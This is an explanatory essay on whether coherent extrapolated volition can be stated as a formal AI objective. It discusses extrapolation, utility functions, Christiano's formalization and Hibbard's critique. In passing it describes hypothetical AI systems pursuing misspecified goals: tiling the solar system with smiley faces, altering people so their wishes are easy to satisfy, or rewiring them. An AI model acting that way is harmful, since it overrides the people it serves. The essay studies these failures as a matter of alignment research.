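# Whether coherent extrapolated volition can be made into a formal objective

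## What CEV proposes and what a formal objective would be

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should try to bring about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in 2004. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought for longer and had become more like the people they hope to be, and it would act on those wishes where they agree. It would not carry out people's orders as given or follow a code of ethics that its programmers had written.

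The argument for such an indirect goal is that whoever writes the goal can make mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that anyone who drew up ten commandments for a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) would get some of them wrong and leave out most of what people care about. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, he gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told such a machine to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. The Greeks would have needed a way to ask for something better than they knew how to describe, and Yudkowsky thinks people today do too. For the same reason, he offered CEV only as an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure the AI would run to work out humanity's volition. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured some other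 procedure, or no AI at all, the initial dynamic would give way to that.

Yudkowsky described CEV in prose, but a machine that optimizes needs a definite objective. It therefore matters whether anyone can express CEV mathematically, and how much of the original idea the mathematical version would keep.

### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky introduces volition with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B. Volition is what a person would want without certain errors and limits. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked without helping him.

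Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in four ways. Fred was disappointed when he opened box A and would have been happier with box B. Fred would predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and chose A only because he thought it fitted that description. And if Fred had known the facts, he would have chosen B. The four descriptions agree in this story, so nobody needs to choose between them in conversation, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose box A holds a drug that leaves whoever opens it blissful and free of regret. The first two descriptions now favour box A, while the third still favours box B. A mathematical definition has to use one of the four, and the wording of CEV mostly follows the fourth, which is about what Fred would choose under better conditions.

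*Extrapolation* is the map from a person as they are to what they would want under those conditions. In the example of the boxes, the step is so short that people barely notice it. Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred's volition would be for the code of a safe superintelligence. Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of these future selves. Yet he already has relevant wishes, since he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

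### The 2004 formula

Yudkowsky defines the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity, "in poetic terms", as what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and also "had grown up farther together". It applies "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". The volition should also be extrapolated and interpreted in the way people wish.

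The first four conditions change the people. *Knew more* covers the diamond case, where Fred's false belief is corrected to find out what he would then ask for. *Thought faster* covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time or brainpower. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. *Were more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that a person disowns. Fred decides to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. *Had grown up farther together* rules out extrapolating each person as if they decided alone in a padded cell, because people's values develop through dealing with others.

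The later wording on Arbital has only three conditions: people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly with better self-control. None of these corresponds to growing up together, so anyone who formalizes CEV has to choose which version to use. The 2004 wording is fuller and sets a stricter test.

Changes like these can make a person very different, and Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how much to trust the result. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

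*Spread* is the degree to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable or differs between possible continuations. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee, your volition about the banana shows spread. *Muddle* is the degree to which a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would not want a banana if given it but would complain indignantly if denied it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him about the diamond, so the distance is short. His change of heart about Steve is at medium distance. The distance would be long if Fred's remote future self came to prize cheesecake above almost everything for reasons that present-day Fred could not follow even in outline.

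The remaining clauses concern how the AI should act on the extrapolated wishes. Where the extrapolation *diverges*, meaning that humanity's future wishes depend on choices it has not yet made, the AI should keep options open and wait. Where wishes *cohere*, it may act. Coherence here means strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, judged by how strongly people hold them as well as how many do. This report uses "consistency" to mean that one person's wishes do not contradict each other. Yudkowsky does not assume that extrapolated wishes will cohere. In a remark quoted in the CEV entry on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, he explains "coherent" as an instruction to act "only on the coherent parts".

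*Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* means that people's own standards determine which of their desires count, so a craving Fred would not want included is left out. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* means that the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

### The mathematical notions

A *utility function* $U : W \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a real number to every world in the set $W$ of possible worlds, with higher numbers for better worlds. For each available action, a machine that maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of every world by the probability of that world given the action, then adds up the products. It chooses the action with the largest sum. Suppose that worlds where Fred gets the diamond have utility 1, all others have utility 0, and the machine is 90% sure that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box B then has an expected utility of 0.9, and handing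 over box A has an expected utility of 0.1, whatever Fred asked for.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* shows how volition might be expressed as a utility function. It defines the utility of a world $w$ as how good a person would judge $w$ to be after an idealized process of reflection. This has the form of a utility function because it assigns a value to each world, but it is not yet mathematical because the "idealized process of reflection" has not been defined as an operation.

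Actual people do not have utility functions to copy. Someone might pick onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. A matching utility function would need $U(\text{onions}) > U(\text{pineapple}) > U(\text{mushrooms}) > U(\text{onions})$, which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Arbital notes that experiments in behavioural economics have found such circular preferences. In *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, a mailing-list message sent a few weeks after the essay, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the AI should therefore work out what extrapolated humankind would *decide*. The original theory of expected utility starts from a set of decisions and infers wants from them: if the decisions satisfy certain consistency axioms, a utility function can summarize them. Asking what humankind would decide is more general than asking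 what it would want, and it still makes sense for people whose decisions no utility function fits.

A mathematical definition that refers to Fred's decisions needs a mathematical object to stand in for Fred. The usual candidate is a *brain emulation*, a program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to respond to any input as that person would. A definition can refer to such a program before anyone has built it, but it must pick out the right one. Authors often do this with a *simplicity prior*, a probability distribution that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions as programs. In the standard version, each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Given a long record of Fred's behaviour, one discards the programs that fail to reproduce it and favours the shortest of the rest.

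Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that if the universe as a whole has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may consist largely of that description. The method would then have described the physics of a universe that contains Fred, without isolating anything about him.

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, if some fact were different. Evaluating one formally means taking a model of the situation, changing one quantity by hand and recalculating whatever depends on it. For example, if we change Fred's belief about the diamond to "box B" and keep his desire for the diamond fixed, he asks for box B. Even this small change requires a choice about whether the altered Fred remembers how he learned about box B or simply finds himself believing it. That choice matters little for a belief about a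 diamond, but it could matter a great deal for a religious conviction or a political loyalty.

### Exact, computable, practical and good

A *formal objective* is a mathematical expression that scores worlds, histories or actions, with every symbol defined. Being formal is different from being computable, being feasible to approximate with available resources, or being something a machine ought to pursue. An objective can have any one of these properties without the others, but discussions of CEV often conflate them.

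A definition can be exact even if no program can compute it. One example is a score over computer programs, where $U(p) = 1$ if the program $p$ eventually stops when run and $U(p) = 0$ if it runs for ever. Every program has exactly one correct score, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure returns the correct score for all of them. The length of the shortest program that outputs a given text is also uncomputable, so a definition built on an unrestricted simplicity prior is uncomputable too.

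A quantity can also be computable in principle but not in practice. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define and hard to calculate. A computer with unlimited time and memory could count them one by one, but just writing the upper limit in binary takes more than $10^{30}$ digits. The count is still easy to approximate, because the prime number theorem puts it at roughly the upper limit divided by $8.8 \times 10^{29}$. Similarly, the hope for a formal CEV is that a capable reasoner might learn a good deal about its value, even though nobody will run the definition. Yudkowsky imagines an approximate extrapolation that gives 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing on some proposition. The prime example shows that such approximations are possible in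 general. No similar theorem is known for human wishes, so it remains open whether CEV can be approximated this way.

An objective can be exact without being good. "The number of smiling faces in the solar system" could be made exact with a little care in defining a face, and a machine could easily estimate it, but Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence with this goal would tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A flattering name doesn't make an objective good either. He notes that one could call a program "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. The program might be well specified, but its output would have nothing to do with Fred.

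"Do what is right" has the opposite defect. Few would object to it as a goal, but it contains no procedure, and Arbital insists that the machine needs an actual computable question, "not a word". That standard is stricter than exactness alone. The best-known attempt at a formal version claims less than full marks on goodness, too: Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, described his own definition as the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", and said in the same abstract that he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. ("Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a goal by way of a procedure for finding it.)

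An exact question is useful even before anyone knows the answer, because people who disagree about the answer can still agree on the question. Arbital describes two physicists who disagree about whether the mass of the electron is $9.1 \times 10^{-28}$ or $9.1 \times 10^{-34}$ grams. Neither will let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither wants to split the difference. But they might agree to program in probability theory and a simplicity prior and let the evidence settle it. CEV aims at the same sort of agreement about values. People can only agree on a common question, however, if it is worded precisely enough that they all interpret it the same way.

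### What a complete formalization must supply

Schematically, a formal CEV might look like this:

$$(s_1^*, \dots, s_n^*) = E_{C,T}(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

$$U(w) = A\big(R(s_1^*, w), \dots, R(s_n^*, w)\big)$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the initial states of $n$ people. $E$ extrapolates them under changes $C$ for a time $T$, $R$ gives each extrapolated person's judgment of the world $w$, and $A$ combines these judgments into one score. $E$ extrapolates everyone at once because the people are supposed to grow up together. Each of these terms involves a decision that the notation doesn't show.

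1. Whose wishes count? Arbital proposes all humans now living, small children and uncontacted tribes included, and leaves out the dead, other mammals and whatever minds may exist elsewhere. Extrapolated humanity could still choose to protect those left out.

2. From what starting state? Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* ties the answer to a person's mind at one particular moment, on the ground that a pill that made you want to commit murder would not make murder right. The same concern applies to the machine itself. As Yudkowsky noted, an AI that aimed to satisfy whatever wishes people happened to have could alter the people so that they were easy to satisfy.

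3. Under which changes? Yudkowsky speaks of inserting knowledge into a mind and letting it think. But some inputs change a mind without informing it. Arbital mentions the possibility of rotating spiral patterns that in effect hack a human brain, so the definition needs a rule that admits arguments and keeps such things out.

4. For how long? In a single answer Yudkowsky mentions sitting down to think for a year and growing up for fifty. Those are different values of $T$, and they may lead to different wishes. $T$ is a *free parameter*, a choice that the definition needs, that affects its output, and that nothing in the 2004 text fixes.

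5. Read out how? For the person with circular tastes in pizza, Arbital suggests looking at what they would choose from all three toppings at once, or at how much they would enjoy each, or at what they would ask for after learning that their preferences go round in a circle. These readouts can select different pizzas.

6. Combined how? If a strong wish of the few can outweigh a mild wish of the many, the definition needs a common scale on which to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

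7. What happens when there is no answer? The essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* gives the name "CEV hypothesis" to the claim that, for a given human, there is some utility function to which that person's values would converge with enough time and resources for reflection. If the hypothesis is false of Fred, then "the utility function Fred's values converge to" refers to nothing, just as the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has no limit.

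For the last case, Yudkowsky says that the AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Writing this into an objective takes some care, because giving every world a default score of 0 when the extrapolation fails gives the machine no more reason to shut down than to do anything else.

The formula also takes $C$, $T$, $R$ and $A$ as given. Under the last two clauses of CEV, the extrapolated people could revise all four, so a complete version would have to let the procedure's output change the procedure's definition without making that definition circular.

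A *partial formalization* is a definition that makes some clauses of CEV exact. No scheme is likely to supply every clause, so it helps to judge a partial formalization one clause at a time. A clause is *defined* if the mathematics specifies it, *delegated* if the definition leaves it to a person whom the definition describes, and *missing* if neither is true. Suppose a toy scheme emulates Fred as he was on 1 January 2004, keeps him for one year in a room with a good library, has him write down a utility function, and maximizes that function. Fred is the *deliberator*, the person whose conclusions the definition adopts. The starting state and the duration are defined. "Knew more" is delegated, because Fred chooses which books to read and may choose badly. "Had grown up farther together" is missing, because he is alone in the room. Everyone else's wishes are also missing, unless Fred's instructions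 tell him to take them into account. In that case they are delegated, and the outcome for everyone else depends on how conscientiously he does so.

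## Why the 2004 statement stayed informal

Yudkowsky did not present the 2004 essay as a specification. Near the end he warns that he has described what he currently wants, not how to achieve it, and that the technical side of the problem requires "actual math".

Where a reader would expect a definition of extrapolation, Yudkowsky writes only that the AI takes Fred's brain state and whatever else it knows, does "something complicated", and arrives at Fred's volition. He calls this step "the dynamic" but does not elaborate. He stipulates the scope of two clauses, introducing each reading with "I arbitrarily declare". He describes distance as short, medium or long, but gives no unit for distance or muddle.

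The essay comes closest to a program where Yudkowsky discusses what to do if people's wishes fail to agree. He says he would accept roughly this rule: extrapolate far enough that people's medium-distance wishes agree and their more distant selves don't veto them. If that fails, try evaluating things in another order. If that fails too, stop, because humankind doesn't seem to want anything. A programmer could write the branching in a few lines, but those lines would call functions for "extrapolate", "agree" and "veto" that the essay never defines.

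The one utility function in the essay belongs to the argument against ten commandments. Yudkowsky imagines human motivation as a sum of hundreds of drives:

$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

Ten commandments would transfer, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms and omit the other 235. Yudkowsky had the notation available but did not use it for CEV.

### Initial dynamic and "Nice Place to Live"

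The essay contains some rules for turning extrapolated wishes into action. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about, and the wishes of incomprehensibly distant future selves would count more as vetoes than as commands. These rules specify whether the AI's influence should increase or decrease as agreement changes, but not by how much. They are still the most detailed part of the proposal, and Yudkowsky changed his mind about them within two days.

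Yudkowsky decided that he had been mixing up two projects: designing an initial dynamic to find out what humanity wants done, and designing a "Nice Place to Live", where people might enjoy spending the future. For the second, he suggests that the AI set a few background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. The rules would work like laws of nature (his example of an existing one is that people age and die), and would be few enough for people to learn. He thinks this would be pleasant, but he keeps it out of the initial dynamic because such provisions are guesses, they add complexity, and some are hard to remove once they are in place. If humanity wants them, a working initial dynamic should be able to find that out.

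The rules on coherence and influence failed this test because they work by compromise. A large majority of extrapolated humanity might want to replace the compromise rule with something better. If the rule also governs changes to itself, the majority has to compromise on how to replace it, and the programmers' first guess may survive indefinitely. Yudkowsky therefore reclassified the rules as features of a Nice Place to Live. He allowed that the initial dynamic might still include them if they didn't obstruct such a replacement.

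Anyone who now turns those rules into a formula is using rules that their author had come to treat as only an option. He still required wishes to cohere, but he gave no other rules for measuring their coherence.

### Informality as a choice

One explanation for the informality is that Yudkowsky could have been more exact but thought it a poor use of effort. He divides the work on a safe superintelligence into three problems. The easiest in theory is keeping a well-specified goal intact while the AI rewrites its own code. The hardest is designing a framework for goals that doesn't lead the AI to wipe out the human species by accident. Choosing "something nice to do with the AI" falls between them in difficulty. He argues that the designer's intentions make no difference to the outcome until someone solves the technical problems, and he compares people who debate the goal to revolutionaries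 drafting a constitution in cafés.

On SL4, the mailing list where Yudkowsky discussed these ideas, anyone who wanted to argue about what CEV would decide had to donate to the Singularity Institute first. A $10 donation bought 48 hours, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity. The fee applied only to speculation about outcomes. People could point out problems or discuss the technical side for free, and the technical side would surely have included a mathematical definition of extrapolation. Yudkowsky's dislike of distraction therefore explains why the essay makes so few predictions about CEV's verdicts, but not why it doesn't define extrapolation mathematically.

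Yudkowsky's plans for building the AI explain more. He thought that writing an extrapolation procedure as an ordinary computer program was "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The programmers would instead teach a generally intelligent AI to extrapolate, and a prose essay is a reasonable way to tell them what to aim for. Yet he also says that the key is to pose the underlying question so that approximating the answer is "a question of simple fact", and teaching alone does not do that. If two AIs with different teachers estimate the number of primes below some limit and their estimates differ, at least one is wrong. But if nobody has fixed what "Fred's volition" refers to, the two AIs may learn to estimate different things, and there would be no fact about which of them has learned the right one.

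Yudkowsky also wanted to specify as little as he could. He writes that the programmers do not have to get the dynamic exactly right the first time. It only has to be good enough to answer a request such as "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run", after which humanity's answer takes over. Every provision the programmers add by hand is another chance for error. When a correspondent asked for protection against a hostile majority, Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. He left the status of chimpanzees to extrapolated humanity for the same reason.

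Yudkowsky gives his reasons for leaving out a bill of rights and the status of chimpanzees, which is good evidence that he omitted them deliberately. But both are policy questions, which a working procedure could answer. He could not leave the definition of extrapolation to the procedure in the same way, because the procedure consists of extrapolation.

### Missing concepts

The other explanation is that nobody, Yudkowsky included, knew how to write the definition. He concedes that the problems he is still working on may be "impossible or ill-defined", and that he may drop CEV in 2005. One of these problems is that CEV is supposed to predict what people will later regret, but whatever it does will change the future it is predicting. Yudkowsky says he is still thinking about the order in which to evaluate these things so that the definition doesn't recurse forever.

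He also has no solution to the worry that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, and he tells the reader to ask again in a year. Forbidding the AI to run such simulations might bias the extrapolation, stop it from starting, or keep it from addressing the question of which simulations are sentient.

Yudkowsky's message about wanting and deciding, sent to the SL4 mailing list on 12 June 2004, shows how basic the difficulty was. He was replying to Michael Roy Ames, who had proposed a tidy reading of CEV in which humanity's volition is *data* that the AI consults to learn what people want before working out how to get there. Yudkowsky rejected this reading, saying that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition" ("collective volition" was his name for CEV at the time). He agreed that his original wording was confusing, but said that he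 was describing a confusing thing.

The distinction changes what a formalization has to contain. On Ames's reading, the AI could have a fixed utility function that refers to people's wishes. Yudkowsky rules out several such functions, including one under which the AI would do what extrapolated humankind would decide. He wants the AI to treat its own decision process as an estimate of humankind's, rather than treat humankind's volition as something external to satisfy. In symbols that he doesn't use, let $D^*(x)$ be what extrapolated humankind would decide in situation $x$, and let $D(x)$ be what the AI decides. The AI tries to bring $D(x)$ close to $D^*(x)$, and the situations $x$ include choices about the AI's own code.

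The message doesn't define $D^*$ or "close." Closeness presumably means resemblance in the respects that matter to extrapolated people, but the purpose of the definition was to find out what matters to them. It can't mean that the AI's code resembles the code people would have chosen, because two programs can differ by one character and have opposite effects.

Yudkowsky proposed starting from a person's decisions, which also requires a way to turn them into something the AI can use. Expected utility is one such abstraction, but it fits some choices badly, such as whether to look for the best option or settle for a good enough one. He wrote that he was "not sure how to formally define" the general task of drawing abstractions from decision processes.

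That admission is hard to reconcile with the idea that he had a formal version in mind and left it out for readability. He deliberately left out most of the policy content, and argued well for doing so, but he left out the central operations because he did not have definitions of them.

### What delegation leaves to specify

Yudkowsky himself rules out one possible defense of CEV, that humanity can supply the missing definitions because the initial dynamic only has to ask it for a better procedure. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", he writes, and the initial dynamic must be "well-defined in an engineering sense" and able to answer extremely complex questions. To find out what method of extrapolation extrapolated people would choose, the AI already needs some method of extrapolation, even if their answer improves on that method or discards it.

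"Well-defined in an engineering sense" is a weaker demand than a formal objective. Engineers rely on plenty of systems that no equation fully describes, provided they can test them. Short extrapolations can be tested. The AI predicts what Fred will ask for when he learns where the diamond is, someone tells him, and his request shows whether the prediction was right. Nobody can run such a test on a prediction of what a hunter-gatherer would think about the code of a superintelligence after fifty years of growth in better company than he actually has. CEV most needs extrapolations of this untestable kind. For these, the definition has to provide the assurance that testing provides elsewhere, so Yudkowsky's engineering standard ends up requiring something close to a formal one.

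Some choices are also hard to correct later. Yudkowsky considers giving each person their own extrapolated wish, with no collective decision, but rejects this as a starting point because it could not be reversed. A collective procedure could later vote to hand everything over to individuals, but separate individual procedures could not redesign the rules under which the individuals interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

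Yudkowsky gives the example of a six-month-old infant. He thinks the infant's mind contains no wish to become an ordinary human adult, and that this idea belongs to its parents. An AI that extrapolated the infant alone might therefore turn it into some other kind of mind, and no one else's objection would count. He concedes that a later civilization might find this perfectly acceptable, but argues that starting collectively keeps both options open. Starting collectively also means that the first version must include some way of combining people's wishes, which the programmers have to write before there is any extrapolated humanity to consult.

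It is uncertain how much the programmers' starting definition affects the outcome. Yudkowsky says different satisfactory starting definitions might all lead to the same final one, or might lead to different ones, each best by its own standard. The second possibility doesn't much worry him as long as people end up somewhere good. He still admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

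### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had criticized the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines for relying on words like "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he credits CEV with removing that ambiguity. His other objections vary in quality, but several concern what a definition would need.

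Hibbard complains that Yudkowsky is inconsistent about how the AI will recognize what people want. Yudkowsky mocks plans that rely on expressions of happiness by warning about tiny smiley faces, yet he promises that if people scream, the rules will change. Hibbard asks why this AI should recognize a scream when other AIs can't tell a person from a drawing. The 2004 essay contains part of an answer. Its warning about smiles concerns what the AI ends up pursuing, and a machine might distinguish people from drawings but still have a goal that drawings satisfy. CEV would also work from a model of the person's mind, so it need not rely on facial expressions. But Hibbard is right that the essay never explains how to get from the model to the volition.

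Hibbard's point about development is also sound. The AI must become very capable before it can extrapolate anyone's volition. Hibbard asks what values will motivate and reinforce its learning until then, given that brains and evolution both depend heavily on reinforcement. Yudkowsky answers that programmers will teach it, but teaching requires some standard of success. If that standard only roughly approximates volition, the AI may learn the approximation instead. A full specification would therefore have to cover the training as well as the final goal.

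Hibbard doubts that the extrapolation would converge, since any prediction yields a range of possible futures and no single volition may hold across all of them. Yudkowsky also expects the AI to extrapolate "a spread-out range of possibilities", and he hopes only that a limited set of emergency measures will be common to most of them. The plan could work even if the possibilities differed on everything else, but it would fail if they had nothing in common. Hibbard points out that an AI that shuts down in that case does nothing to stop other people from building a worse one.

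Two further objections are weaker. Hibbard objects that CEV assumes a "final" state of human history, but Yudkowsky offered it as a first procedure and expected humanity to replace it. Hibbard also invokes Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the institute's plan to prove that an AI's goal would stay fixed as it changed itself. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, but not that a statement about a particular AI's goal is one of them. This objection would also apply to preserving any goal, not just CEV.

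Hibbard proposed instead that the AI recognize human happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's into one value by "some formula", and weight the future heavily. His short summary leaves the formula as unspecified as Yudkowsky's "something complicated", though Hibbard's inputs are easier to observe.

### Later restatements

Later writers at the same institute placed CEV within moral philosophy. Nick Tarleton's 2010 paper on it is subtitled *A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an all-powerful genie that will enforce any consistent moral theory across the universe with complete literalness. A genie told to minimize suffering would painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that desire is easy to satisfy and never conflicts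 with anyone else's. Muehlhauser and Helm end by recommending "ideal preference theories", the family to which CEV belongs, as a promising approach to developing a machine ethics. These theories tie value to what people would want under better conditions, but the recommendation does not specify which conditions are better or how to compute anyone's preferences under them.

The Arbital article is Yudkowsky's fullest restatement, and it has no formal definition either; if anything, it moves further from one. He writes that even terms such as "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden", and he proposes to build up to them in layers. The bottom layer is a system that learns goals. It learns to do what its operators mean rather than what they literally say, and the operators then rely on that skill when they tell it to carry out CEV. The intermediate skill, he says, would have to be "taught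 rather than formally specified". In 2004 he had planned to teach an AI to extrapolate, but in the article he would first teach it to understand instructions and then instruct it to extrapolate.

The article adds fallback stages, but each uses the same undefined extrapolation as the one before. For example, if most of humanity turned out to be irredeemably selfish, the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could be used to reject the result. The AI would then try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky works through a small numerical example of bargaining between extrapolated people, but he uses it to reject one way of combining their wishes and does not propose another.

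In the 2004 text, Yudkowsky wrote "This essay is already obsolete!", referring to his having confused the initial dynamic with a Nice Place to Live. He then corrected the confusion but kept CEV as the initial dynamic. His words therefore do not support an older LessWrong wiki entry's claim that he "considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication", which would make the search for a formal version look pointless. The current LessWrong entry, last edited in April 2026, no longer contains the claim.

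Yudkowsky later changed his mind about when to use CEV. In 2004 he planned it for the first superintelligence. On Arbital he calls it the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence that one can align perfectly, but far too hard for a first attempt unless the concept proves "formally simpler than it currently seems" and there is a great deal of time to prepare. He thinks the first AI should carry out limited tasks, and that CEV might be what everyone agrees to do with the second. In a 2023 note, he suggests that humans at their present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV at all.

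The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still proposes CEV. Its page *Aligned to whom?* acknowledges "thorny implementation details" and argues that they should wait until someone knows how to aim a superintelligence at anything.

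## Extrapolation: defining what a person would want under better conditions

To replace Yudkowsky's "something complicated", a formal definition has to spell out the function $E$, which turns a person's present state $s$ into an extrapolated state $s^*$. The changes $C$ then become a schedule that runs for a time $T$, and each change on it is a map $c_i$ from one state of mind to another. Telling Fred where the diamond is would be one such map. If $D_t$ stands for what a person's own thinking does to their state in time $t$, then for one person

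$$s^* = E_{C,T}(s) = D_{t_k}c_k \cdots D_{t_2}c_2\,D_{t_1}c_1(s), \qquad t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_k = T.$$

Read from right to left, the formula applies the first change to the person, lets them think for a time $t_1$, applies the second change, and so on. Representing people as growing up together would require maps that act on many people's states at once, but most of the difficulties already arise with one person.

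A definition could also skip the process and describe only the result. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) distinguishes these two approaches. An *idealized* agent has certain properties, such as knowing every logical truth, regardless of how it came to have them. An *extrapolated* agent is what the person would be like after specified changes or experiences. CEV uses extrapolation, and a good reason to prefer it is that a process at least connects the result to the person it started from. Idealization doesn't require this connection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what an ant, or a rock, would value if it had full information. One can imagine a godlike mind and call it the fully informed version of the rock, but almost nothing about the rock determines what that mind wants.

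### The easy case

In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, Yudkowsky describes the simplest extrapolation. A person is about to drink a glass of bleach that they think is water. The AI has an accurate model of how this person makes decisions. If the model separates what the person wants for its own sake from what the person believes, the AI can substitute its own beliefs for the person's and run the model again.

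Suppose a person is 99.9% sure that a glass holds water, and values drinking water at 10, drinking bleach at −1,000 and not drinking at 0. Drinking has an expected utility of $0.999 \times 10 - 0.001 \times 1000 = 8.99$, so the person drinks. The AI is 99% sure that the glass holds bleach. Replacing the person's beliefs with the AI's changes the expected utility of drinking to $0.01 \times 10 - 0.99 \times 1000 = -989.9$, so the modelled choice is not to drink. This result does not depend on the order in which the AI learned about the glass or on how long the person thinks.

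This works because the values stay fixed while the beliefs change. Carlsmith imagines a machine with a "utility function slot" where its programmers wrote its goal. Anyone could make the machine smarter and then check the slot to confirm that the goal had not changed. As far as anyone knows, people have no such slot. Carlsmith lists eight cases in which someone seems to be wrong about what to value. Only one, about a man who cares about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unconscious robot, clearly resembles the bleach case. The other seven include a woman who would give up her moral theory if she learned of its odd implications, and a man who knows that $10,000 would save several lives but is inclined to buy a piano with it. He would give the money away if he pictured those lives more vividly. In these two cases the new values come from the extrapolation process itself, so nobody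 can use them to check it.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He expects an accurate model of a human to be "a highly messy structure", and he doubts that changing a few beliefs and running the model forward would produce a consistent utility function. (How to find any values at all in behaviour or in a brain is a further problem, which later schemes take up directly.)

### What the clauses of CEV have to supply

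*Knew more* requires a list of facts that goes beyond what people know today. Otherwise a person's good would depend implausibly on the science of their day, as the philosopher Don Loeb argues in a passage Gwern reports in the LessWrong essay *Against utilitarianism*. But no human could remember a list of all the facts, so the definition would have to enlarge Fred's memory before it could inform him. The form of each fact matters too. The man with the piano already knows how many lives his money would save, but he changes his mind when he pictures them.

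Some inputs to extrapolation are hard to classify as information. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Suppose an altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his extrapolation includes reading the novel, his extrapolated self is an egoist who is glad to have read it. If it leaves the novel out, whoever designed the extrapolation has decided that the novel corrupts people, when it might instead teach them something.

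One possible filter would exclude any influence that would have worked regardless of its content, such as a speaker who could have talked the listener into anything. This would remove some kinds of manipulation, but also people's love for their home towns, since most of them would have grown attached to a different town if they had grown up there. It would allow a novel's influence, because that depends on what the novel says.

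*Thought faster* seems easier to define if it means only speed. A simulated Fred who runs a thousand times faster in a closed room has the same thoughts and reaches the same conclusions as a slow one, so speed only makes a large $T$ practical. But Yudkowsky extends the phrase to thinking *smarter*, through "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes" that use more computing power or more neurons. Extra neurons alter $D$, the way Fred gets from one thought to the next, and it is unclear which alterations count as straightforward.

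Changing Fred gradually, so that each version closely resembles the one before, would not solve the problem, because a long chain of small steps can end anywhere. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. The being says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has understood something he would care about or has simply become an alien. Yudkowsky's measure of distance would show that the being is far from the present Carlsmith, but without a unit it can't determine where the extrapolation should stop.

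The condition *were more the people we wished we were* requires a way to find a person's wishes about their own wishes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred plans to kill Steve. The AI finds the hatred behind the plan, works out what Fred would want with less of it, and checks that his hope of outgrowing hatred would get stronger over the years, even after he stopped believing in the "celestial beings of pure energy" he hopes to join. A formal version would need to define each of these operations, including what it means to reduce one emotion without changing the rest of Fred.

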